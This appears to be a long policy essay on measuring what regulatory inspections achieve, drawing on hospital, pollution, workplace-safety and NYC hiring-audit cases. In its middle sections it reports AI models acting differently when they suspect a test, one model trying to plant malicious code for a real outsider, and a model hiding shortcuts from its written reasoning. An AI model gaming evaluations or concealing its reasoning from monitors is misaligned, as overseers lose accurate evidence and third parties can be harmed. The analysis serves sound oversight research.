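Organisations can easily prepare for inspections when the dates are published, so surprise visits should give a more accurate picture. Raji and colleagues cite a 2013 study of nursing homes by Klerks and colleagues, which found that unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care and could also reduce the burden of inspection. Announced inspections may be better at finding organisational problems, presumably because the right managers and documents are available. An AI regulator could reasonably use announced visits to examine how a company makes decisions and surprise visits to see how it operates day to day.

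A surprise inspection can stop staff from preparing for it, but they can still change what they do once the inspectors arrive. In hospitals, this seems to save lives. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, sends its inspectors without notice. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, comparing those admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. According to a summary by Healthcare Dive, 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks.

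The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the fall was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to very large. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in admissions during inspections, which suggests that hospitals did not produce this result by turning patients away.

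Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Jena suggests in Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* that they may have been more focused and less distracted. Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that the same vigilance all year at large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths, which assumes that staff could sustain one week's vigilance all year.

The comparison also cannot measure the overall benefit of accreditation, only the temporary part of its effect. The hospitals were accredited in every week of the study, so any lasting benefit cancels out, as the effect of a threat does when every firm faces it.

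A regulator can measure the effect of advance notice by inspecting 400 firms, giving a random half of them a month's warning, and comparing the results. If inspectors find serious faults at 20% of the warned firms and 35% of the others, then a warning leads about 43% of the firms where a surprise visit would have found serious faults to hide or fix them. A surprise visit to the warned firms three months later would help to show whether the repairs lasted.

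### A product that responded to the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, so the cars could pass even if the testing laboratory was careful and honest. In ordinary driving, they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The problem came to light after researchers at West Virginia University attached instruments to cars and measured the exhaust on the road.

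The researchers succeeded because they measured the cars in ordinary use. The software reacted to the test conditions and not to the date, so surprise inspections would not have helped. More laboratory tests, or tests by a more independent laboratory, would have produced the same reassuring results.

An AI company may take more care while evaluators are present, as hospital staff do. Its model may also behave differently when something about a task suggests a test, even if the company doesn't want it to. A study of how AI oversight affects harm therefore has to consider the behaviour of both the company and the model.

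### Models that suspect a test

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and the reasoning often mentions that the task may be a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

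The figure of 96% is alarming, but by itself it doesn't show that the model behaved any differently. A driver may suspect that there is a speed camera around every corner and drive at the same speed anyway. If tests and real tasks are otherwise alike, the error in a test score is

failure rate in real use − failure rate in tests = (p − q) × (u − s)

where p is the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, q is the share of real tasks in which it does, u is its failure rate when it has no suspicion and s is its failure rate when it does. If suspicion makes no difference to conduct, u equals s and the error is zero, however large p is. The error is also zero if the model is just as suspicious in real use. That is a real possibility, since some models state that they are in a simulation even when they are working for customers.

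Developers publish much more about p than about the rest of the formula. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, and found that awareness of a test seemed to affect a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that estimate a reader can't tell which way to adjust the model's safety scores.

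### Whether suspicion changes conduct

The few attempts to measure the effect have produced different results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real tasks. All six models did worse in the tests, so the test scores alone would overstate how dangerous they were.

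They then varied what they told the models. Saying only that the task was an evaluation had no significant effect. Saying what the evaluation measured substantially raised the success rate, and giving a false purpose substantially lowered it. This suggests that what a model infers about the testers' aims affects its behaviour more than whether it detects a test. The gap between tests and real use is less certain than the experimental result, because it depends on how well the researchers matched the two sets of tasks. If the tests contained harder cases, models would do worse on them for that reason alone.

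*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in the opposite direction, from a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment used a task that tempts a model to cheat. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line hints at what the test measures, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. It comes from a couple of days' work on one task, which peralice chose as the most telling from earlier experiments, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it suggests that an estimate for one model may be wrong for its successor.

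The difficulty is most obvious in a case where Britain's AI Security Institute investigated an accident in its own testing. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to a real person unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how often eight models would attempt something similar. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Three newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1% of runs.

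The newer models scored better, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. If a government had introduced compulsory audits between the two generations of models, a researcher using these scores to evaluate the audits would have the same problem.

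Measured failure rates could fall sharply without models becoming any safer, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 6% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and in 1% when it does. It suspects 5% of tests, so its measured failure rate is 5.75%. Its successor behaves the same way but suspects 95% of tests, so its measured rate is 1.25%, which is 78% lower. If neither model suspects a test while working for customers, both still fail in 6% of real tasks.

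A model that knows it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. It might have been more careful if it had believed that a real person would suffer. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. That seems right, because Mythos 5 also told itself that its target was simulated when the target was real. A failed test shows that a model will do something dangerous under some conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in use.

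Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment before the July attack and gradually added information showing that the target was a real person. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was outside its task. But when they let it continue the task with the same information, it went on with the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. An oversight regime that scored models on their answers to such questions could record a large improvement while the models' actions stayed the same.

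### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

Even a measure of actions can fail if it counts only the actions that a model mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google meant to penalise a model during training for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

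An overseer who saw only the written reasoning would have reported that the penalty had worked. Google noticed the problem because it could detect shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention, and it cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. This was a single accident, so the exact figures may not apply to other models, but a regulator could easily be misled in the same way. If a regulator fined companies for each dangerous intention that appeared in their models' reasoning, companies would have a reason to train the models not to write them down, and the number recorded would fall whether or not the models became safer.

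As with incident reports, researchers need to estimate what share of the model's shortcuts appears in its reasoning, both before and after the regime begins. They can do this by checking the finished work for shortcuts in a random sample of tasks, including those where the reasoning shows no sign of one.

### Measuring the gap in an effect study

It is safest to measure the main outcome with data that the oversight regime doesn't use. Zou used satellite data, and Barnett and colleagues used Medicare's records of deaths. Neither the polluters nor the hospitals had any reason to make those numbers look better for inspectors. Studies of AI oversight could use the insurance and bank records described earlier.

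Such a source stays useful only while nobody is punished or rewarded for what it contains. If the EPA had announced in 2001 that it would fine counties using satellite images taken at about 10:30 each morning, cities might have learned to keep the air clean at 10:30. A regulator should therefore agree not to use the study's outcome data for enforcement until the study ends, except where the data reveal an immediate danger. The drawback is that the regulator can't act on the best measure of harm, which is the one it would most like to use. It can reduce this drawback by holding back only a random sample of the data and using the rest for enforcement.

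Where test results are the only outcome that is practical to measure, the timing of tests should be unpredictable. More frequent tests may help too. Around pollution monitors that took readings every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, which could easily be chance, although the gap was significant around those far from any daily monitor. For simple products such as a CV screener, secret test cases sent through an ordinary customer account avoid most of the problem. They work less well for an AI agent that spends hours on a task and can examine its surroundings. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their analysis because it was so aware of the simulation that they couldn't trust the results.

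Researchers should compare how such systems behave in tests and in real use. They could draw a random sample of real tasks from a company's logs, remove personal details, and mix them with test transcripts of the same kind of task. Graders who don't know which are which would judge them all by the same standard. Someone other than the company should draw the sample, because a company that chose the transcripts could make the gap between tests and real use look small. The graders should also record how difficult each task was, so that the researchers can compare tasks of similar difficulty.

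One comparison isn't enough for an effect study, because the gap may change when the regime starts. Suppose researchers measure both rates before and after an audit law:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in tests | 8% | 3% | −5 points |
| Failures in real use | 9% | 7% | −2 points |
| Gap | 1 point | 4 points | +3 points |

Someone who looked only at the tests would credit the law with a fall of 5 points, but 3 of those points come from the wider gap between tests and real use. If the gap had stayed at 1 point, the test scores would have measured the fall correctly, despite being too optimistic in both periods. We would still need a comparison group to tell whether the law caused the fall of 2 points in real use.

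Estimating the gap takes a lot of data. With 1,000 real tasks from each period, the fall from 9% to 7% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so it could be due to chance. With 4,000 from each period, the margin would be about 1.2 points. Measuring rarer failures takes far more tasks. If graders find no failures in 3,000 real tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean thousands of failures a day for a product that people use millions of times a day.

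## Working out what an extra inspection buys

Whether a government should pay for more inspections depends on the marginal effect, which is the harm that one more inspection would prevent. Even a reliable estimate of the total harm that a regime prevents gives only the average effect, which is that total divided by the number of inspections. The two effects can differ a lot.

Suppose a regulator inspects 300 clinics that use AI, starting with the riskiest. Each visit costs $10,000, and preventing one harm is worth $5,000.

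| Clinics inspected | Cost | Harms prevented | Value of harms prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 100 | $1 million | 1,000 | $5 million |
| Next 100 | $1 million | 300 | $1.5 million |
| Last 100 | $1 million | 100 | $0.5 million |
| All 300 | $3 million | 1,400 | $7 million |

The last 100 visits cost twice as much as the harm they prevent is worth, and any further visits would go to even safer clinics. The average visit prevents harm worth about $23,000, but that average is not a good reason to expand the programme.

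Extra visits can achieve more than earlier ones. In the deterrence model described earlier, raising the inspection rate from 1% to 5% might change nothing because the expected penalty stays below the cost of complying, while raising it from 9% to 10% might lead many firms to comply. A regulator has to measure the marginal effect because the average effect isn't a safe guide to it.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

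In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured what extra inspections achieved at 960 highly polluting plants in Gujarat. They ran this experiment alongside their trial of auditors. A lottery chose half the plants for extra visits, and new inspection teams received a random list of those plants each morning. Officials could still send their ordinary teams wherever they liked.

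An earlier version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) gives the detailed results. The last row comes from an independent survey that the regulator had agreed not to use for enforcement.

| | Ordinary inspections | With extra random inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per plant per year | 1.40 | 3.24 |
| Plants found above 5 times the limit in the first year | 33 | 35 |
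| Plants found above 10 times the limit in the first year | 12 | 10 |
| Pollution readings within the limit | 61% | about 65% |

Citations for violations also more than doubled. But the improvement in compliance was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.087), and average pollution didn't fall significantly. Anyone who judged the programme by its visits and citations alone would have called it a success.

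The ordinary inspections found roughly one extreme polluter for every 20 visits. The extra inspections, about 880 a year, found only two more extreme polluters than were found in the comparison group, or one for every 440 extra visits. Although the regulator visited 44% of plants less than once a year, it already knew where most of the extreme polluters were and visited some plants as often as nine times a year.

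The extra visits found many more plants that were moderately over the limit, but the regulator rarely imposed costly penalties on such plants. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the researchers, argues that an average plant would escape punishment even if inspectors came every day. Most plants already had pollution control equipment but little reason to pay to run it.

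Extra visits may also achieve less where a regulator has other good sources of information. Some plants in this experiment were also in the auditor trial. More inspections and better audits each seemed to reduce pollution somewhat, but combining them didn't reduce it further. Duflo and colleagues call the size of this interaction puzzling. One explanation they suggest is that the audits revealed little that inspectors hadn't already found. An AI regulator planning to fund both audits and inspections should test them together before assuming that it will get the full benefit of each.

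### Random visits against chosen ones

The experiment measured what random visits achieved. Duflo and colleagues used a model to estimate what the regulator would have achieved with the same number of visits to plants of its choice. They worked out from the regulator's records what penalties a plant could expect at each level of pollution. They combined this with survey data on maintenance costs, and used the lottery to help estimate how far pollution fell when a plant ran its equipment. They then simulated how plants would respond to different ways of allocating inspections. In these simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

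The experiment supports the direction of this result, because random visits did not find more extreme polluters. The factor of three is much less certain. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) gives a baseline estimate that a plant cuts its pollution by about 52% when it runs its equipment. That figure ranges from 45% to 66% depending on how much the researchers assume maintenance costs vary between plants. Assuming that the regulator already targets its visits optimally changes the estimate even more.

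The factor of three also depends on Gujarat's penalties. If the regulator had regularly fined plants for polluting at twice the limit, a random visit would have been more likely to lead to a fine, and the advantage of choosing the dirtiest plants would probably have been smaller. Changing the penalties might do more good than changing the targeting. The researchers recommend penalties that are milder but more certain.

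A regulator could test directly how much its own judgement about which firms to inspect helps to reduce harm. It could give every regional office money for extra inspections, let a random half of the offices choose which firms to visit, and have the other half pick firms by lottery. Independent teams would then measure harm in every region. Gujarat's regulator has only 19 regional offices, so it would get an imprecise answer, but a national regulator with 100 offices could learn a lot.

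### Using OSHA's lottery to choose targets

OSHA already targeted workplaces with high injury rates, but a high past rate doesn't guarantee that an inspection will prevent many injuries. The lottery let researchers look for better targets. According to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), they planned from the start to identify the types of workplace where inspections work best.

The lottery helps because it creates a fair comparison within each type of workplace. Suppose large nursing homes with rising injury rates average 9 serious injuries when the lottery chooses them for inspection and 12 when it doesn't, while small warehouses average 5 either way. Inspectors should then go to the nursing homes, where each inspection prevents an average of 3 serious injuries.

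Johnson, Levine and Toffel used machine learning to make many such comparisons at once, based on facts such as a workplace's industry, size, past injuries and past inspections. They trained one model to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent and another to predict how many would happen without an inspection. They built the models on a random half of the lottery data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 random splits so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky split.

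Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the predicted reduction was largest. The Regulatory Review puts the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. Johnson and colleagues also found that targeting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. That makes sense if an inspection prevents a similar percentage of injuries almost everywhere, because it would then prevent more injuries at workplaces that have more of them.

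This is useful for a new AI regulator, because the regulator can learn to predict harm from ordinary records, but would need to assign inspections by lottery, or something like it, to predict their effect. It would still need evidence that the firms that cause the most harm respond to inspections. It should also avoid ranking firms by the incidents they report themselves, since that would reward the firms that hide the most.

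The simulation has held up well in the checks that were possible. The gains were similar when Johnson and colleagues trained the models only on data from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to later years, as OSHA would have had to do. The model of injury levels also predicted injuries about as accurately at workplaces outside the lottery as at those in it, but the researchers could not check the predicted effects of inspection there in the same way.

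The simulation also assumes that a new targeting rule wouldn't change behaviour at workplaces that OSHA doesn't inspect. Johnson and colleagues tested this at OSHA's cutoffs, where a slightly higher injury rate raised the chance of inspection by about 30 percentage points. Among workplaces that OSHA hadn't selected for inspection, those just above a cutoff had about as many injuries as those just below. This is only modest evidence that the threat of inspection had no effect. Employers didn't know they were on the list, and the estimates can't rule out a change in injuries of around 10%.

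### Targeting that firms can see coming

A targeting rule is more likely to deter firms if they understand it. Texas publishes rules that give each plant two scores, one for its own record of environmental violations and one for the record of all the plants its owner runs. The state inspects plants with worse scores more often, so a company caught in a violation at one plant can expect more inspections at its others.

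*Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) uses data on 7,379 plants to model what would happen if Texas raised the chance of inspection by an average of 10 percentage points. For companies with several plants, it estimates that the social cost of pollution would be 55% lower if the extra inspections went to plants with bad records than if they were assigned without regard to records. It would be 76% lower if they went to plants whose owners had bad records.

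They attribute most of the benefit of using owners' records to the incentive it gives owners, and a much smaller part to better information about where to look. They assume in their model that owners understand the scores and weigh the consequences for all their plants, so they may overstate the deterrent effect. They also put a value on pollution partly by inferring the regulator's priorities from its past inspections, but direct measures of pollution gave similar results.

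An AI regulator could apply the same idea to companies that sell several products. A serious fault in a company's hiring tool could make the regulator more likely to inspect its tenant-screening and lending tools. The rule would have to be public to influence how companies behave.

### Keeping some visits random

Random visits are a good way to learn, but targeted visits prevent more harm. If a regulator targets every visit, its information gets worse over time. For example, if officials believe small vendors are safe and never visit them, they will never find a fault that would change their minds. The regulator also loses the comparison it needs to tell whether its targeted visits work.

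The regulator can avoid this by reserving a share of its visits for a lottery. Suppose it can make 500 visits a year, and that a targeted visit prevents three harms while a random one prevents one. If it targets every visit, it prevents 1,500 harms. If it makes 100 of them random, it prevents

400 × 3 + 100 × 1 = 1,300 harms

With the reserve, inspections therefore prevent 200 fewer harms a year at first. If the regulator uses what it learns to raise the yield of a targeted visit from 3 to 3.5, the total returns to 1,500, the same as without the reserve. In a new field such as AI, where officials know little about which firms cause harm, an improvement of that size seems quite achievable. A regulator with good predictions could keep a smaller reserve.

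The random visits will be most useful for budget decisions if many of them go to firms near the cutoff for a visit. Suppose the regulator ranks 3,000 firms and can usually visit the top 500. It could visit the top 400 and assign the other 100 visits by lottery among the firms ranked 401 to 600. Comparing the chosen firms with the others in that range would show what a visit achieves for the firms that would gain or lose one if the budget changed. The regulator should also send some random visits to low-ranked firms, to find out whether the ranking misses dangerous ones.

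A regulator can use a small reserve of random visits to find common faults quickly, but it needs longer to learn whether visits reduce harm. If inspectors find serious faults at 20 of 100 randomly chosen firms, the true rate is probably between 12% and 28%. The same 100 visits would almost certainly be too few to detect a 10% fall in harm, so the regulator would need to combine results from several years of using the same procedure, just as the OSHA researchers combined ten years of lotteries.

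### What OSHA paid to prevent an injury

Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* puts OSHA's average cost per inspection at about $3,400. Dividing this by the average number of serious injuries an inspection prevents gives the cost per injury prevented. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury cost society about $41,600 in 2005 prices, including medical care, lost wages and lost work at home.

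| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries prevented per inspection | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Cost to OSHA per injury prevented | $4,250 | about $1,400 |
| Value of injuries prevented per inspection | about $33,000 | about $100,000 |

Even on the lower estimate, the injuries prevented were worth almost ten times what OSHA spent. An inspection would cover its cost to OSHA if it prevented only 0.08 injuries. But the lower estimate has a p-value of 0.07, which implies a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 1.7 injuries, so the inspections may have prevented none.

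These figures are probably close to the marginal effect of a modest budget increase, because the lottery would have assigned a few more inspections to similar workplaces on the same list. A large increase would have sent inspectors to safer workplaces, where an inspection might prevent fewer injuries.

The calculation leaves out what employers spend on new equipment, training and time with inspectors. If an average inspection led an employer to spend more than about $30,000, the total cost would exceed the lower estimate of the benefit. Fines are different because they transfer money from the employer to the government.

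Inspections may also lead some workers to lose their jobs. *Heterogeneous Enforcement*, a study that matched fined plants with similar plants that weren't fined, found that employment fell by about 1% after fines of more than $100 per worker, and that the chance of closure rose by 70%. Plants with low fines became less likely to close. In the OSHA lottery, inspections had no significant effect on employment or survival, but this average could hide opposite effects at different plants. The matching study has the usual weakness that heavily fined plants may have been in trouble anyway.

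Some benefits are missing too, such as fewer minor injuries and fewer injuries at the same company's other sites. The estimate of up to $850 million in social value from better targeting is incomplete in the same way. It is close to 16,000 injuries multiplied by about $53,500, the cost of a serious injury in 2018 prices, so it doesn't appear to subtract any extra spending by employers.

Inspecting a frontier AI developer would cost far more than inspecting a factory. METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks. If each week of an expert's time costs $5,000, that is about $140,000, or about the cost of 40 OSHA inspections. Such a study could still be excellent value if it prevented a major disaster, but its value would depend almost entirely on how likely it was to do so, which nobody can estimate well.

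### Harm that moves elsewhere

The cost per harm prevented will look too low if some of the harm only moves to places that the regulator doesn't measure. Leisten and Vreugdenhil cite two studies which found that companies shifted pollution from plants regulated under the US Clean Air Act to other plants they owned, although they found little sign of this in Texas. Researchers call such movement displacement, and should subtract it from the benefits:

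net harm prevented = fall in harm at covered firms − rise in harm elsewhere caused by the regime

Displacement can be harmless or even helpful. Kenya's inspections led patients to move from private clinics to public ones, which helped them if the public clinics were safer.

A clinic that closes after an inspection could also reopen without a licence under another name. The closure would still appear as a success in the official record. To detect this, researchers should look for every clinic open in the area at the end of the study, instead of relying on the list from the start, and record who runs each new one. They can then exclude closures where the clinic only changed its name.

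AI users may switch to a developer that the rules don't cover. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot that causes 10 harms per 1,000 users. An inspection leads to new safeguards that reduce this to 6, but the safeguards annoy 2,000 users, who switch to an unregulated chatbot that causes 15 harms per 1,000 users.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harms from the inspected chatbot | 100 | 48 |
| Harms to users who switched | 0 | 30 |
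| Total | 100 | 78 |

The company's own records would show a 52% fall in harm, but the real fall would be 22%. If the inspection cost $52,000, the regulator would calculate a cost of $1,000 per harm prevented, when the true figure was about $2,400. If more than 44% of users switched, the inspection would increase harm overall. Researchers could measure this displacement by regularly asking a random sample of people which chatbots they use and sending the same secret test cases to all of those chatbots.

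People who switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to track. Download counts are a poor measure, because one copy may serve thousands of people and another may never run at all. For a crime such as fraud, it would be better to start from the victims and have investigators identify the model used wherever they can. Suppose they trace 400 cases to covered models and 100 to open-weight ones in the year before a rule, and 200 and 250 in the year after. Cases involving covered models fell by 200 while the others rose by 150, so displacement could have cancelled three-quarters of the benefit. The true share may be smaller, because open-weight models might have become more popular anyway. It could also be larger if investigators miss more of the open-weight cases because no provider has records of them.

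A developer that faces checks only before it releases a model may keep the model for internal use. The public can't misuse it directly, but the developer's own AI agents could still cause harm, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. A regulator could require developers to report when they first use each model internally, how much computing power they devote to internal use, and any incidents that result. If the gap between first internal use and release grows after a rule takes effect, developers may be avoiding the checks, or they may be using the time to fix faults. Records of what they changed during the delay, and the rate of internal incidents, would help distinguish these explanations.

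## A worked trial design for New York City's hiring-algorithm audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is probably the best place to try these methods on AI oversight. It has been in force for more than three years, it applies to any employer in the city that uses certain hiring software, and anyone can check part of what it requires online. Researchers have studied the paperwork it produces, but those studies can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

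### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law took effect in January 2023 and enforcement began that July 5, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per day.

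For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most selected group that it selects

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that number, although the employer may be breaking other laws.

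Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. The law applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

### What employers have posted

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so about 5% of the employers had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figure may not hold for restaurants or warehouses.

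A missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The employer might not use such a tool, might think the law doesn't cover it, or might have put the report where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, which may be because employers withheld the low ones. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This could be rational, because a low ratio might help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines.

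Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, in 44 reports, from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is more consistent with the earlier finding than it seems, because each audit reports many ratios. If every audit contained 25 independent ratios, each with a 3% chance of being below 0.8, more than half of audits would include at least one low ratio.

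The reported ratios are also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. That is an extreme assumption, and the share falls to 28% if those applicants resemble the rest. Some audits used invented test data, and at least one took its scores from a random number generator, so its results don't show how the tool treats people.

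### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

The New York State Comptroller examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period.

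The gap between 1 and 17 shows that the number of violations found depends heavily on who looks for them. It doesn't show how many employers break the law, because neither review covered employers that had posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits.

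The city has changed some of its approach since then. In June 2025, the then-commissioner told the City Council that the department had received no new resources for the law and would take an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). After the Comptroller's audit, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt reported these commitments on the blog of DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law and may gain from stricter enforcement.

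The department may be more willing to look for violations now. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as a bigger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's October article *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within the department. The city has also ordered a study of hiring tools, but New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) limits it to their effects on municipal employees.

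### Why the audits can't show less discrimination

None of this evidence measures discrimination at the same employers before the law, or at similar employers not subject to it. The law might have reduced discrimination despite the low posting rate, for example if vendors repaired their tools before selling them in New York, or it might have achieved nothing. Comparing audits from different years doesn't help much, because Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some successors seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report.

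Even a complete set of accurate audits could miss discrimination, because auditors can combine results for different jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. In total, it selects 80 of 200 applicants from each group, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white selection rate is 1, even though it is 0.5 in finance.

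*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found roughly this pattern at a vendor that screens applicants for many employers. The study analysed 4 million applications to 1,700 positions, taking each position separately. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that 26% of Black applicants had applied to at least one position where the tool's selection rates violated the four-fifths rule for their group. These violations were not visible in the averages across all positions.

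Averages can also hide gaps at individual stages of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona where women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired. The kind of audit Local Law 144 requires would have found no significant gap. But for jobs with mid-level salaries, women and men reached the shortlist at different rates, with an impact ratio of 0.786.

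Impact ratios can also change for reasons unrelated to discrimination. If an employer advertises more widely and attracts more women with little experience, the ratio for women may fall even though the tool treats equally qualified men and women alike. A study of the law's effects therefore needs a separate measure of how employers treat comparable applicants.

### Drawing up the list and holding the lottery

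The proposed trial would test whether proactive inspections make Local Law 144 more effective. It couldn't measure the law's overall effect, because every employer in the city is already subject to it.

Researchers should build the list of employers from job advertisements rather than from posted audits. The list could include every employer that advertised at least 20 jobs in the city during the previous year, and record whose software runs each application page, which is often clear from the web address. Researchers shouldn't ask employers before the draw whether they use a covered tool, because asking would alert both groups that someone was checking.

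Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had posted what seemed to be results from the same analysis of tools made by the vendor HireVue. Because employers share vendors in this way, the trial could use the two-stage lottery described earlier. Suppose the list contains 2,680 employers and 40 vendors, with 67 employers each. Researchers would match vendors of similar size in pairs, draw one vendor from each pair, and then draw half of its customers:

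| | Employers | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by lottery, with a drawn vendor | 670 | Yes |
| Not drawn, with a drawn vendor | 670 | No |
| With a vendor that was not drawn | 1,340 | No |

In practice a few vendors would have far more customers than the others, which would make the vendor comparison less precise.

Inspectors would ask each chosen employer for a list of all software that scores or ranks candidates, watch a recruiter use that software, and check how much weight the score carries. They would then read the audit and the notices, set a deadline for correcting any violation, and fine employers that missed it. The department would continue to investigate complaints about employers in every group.

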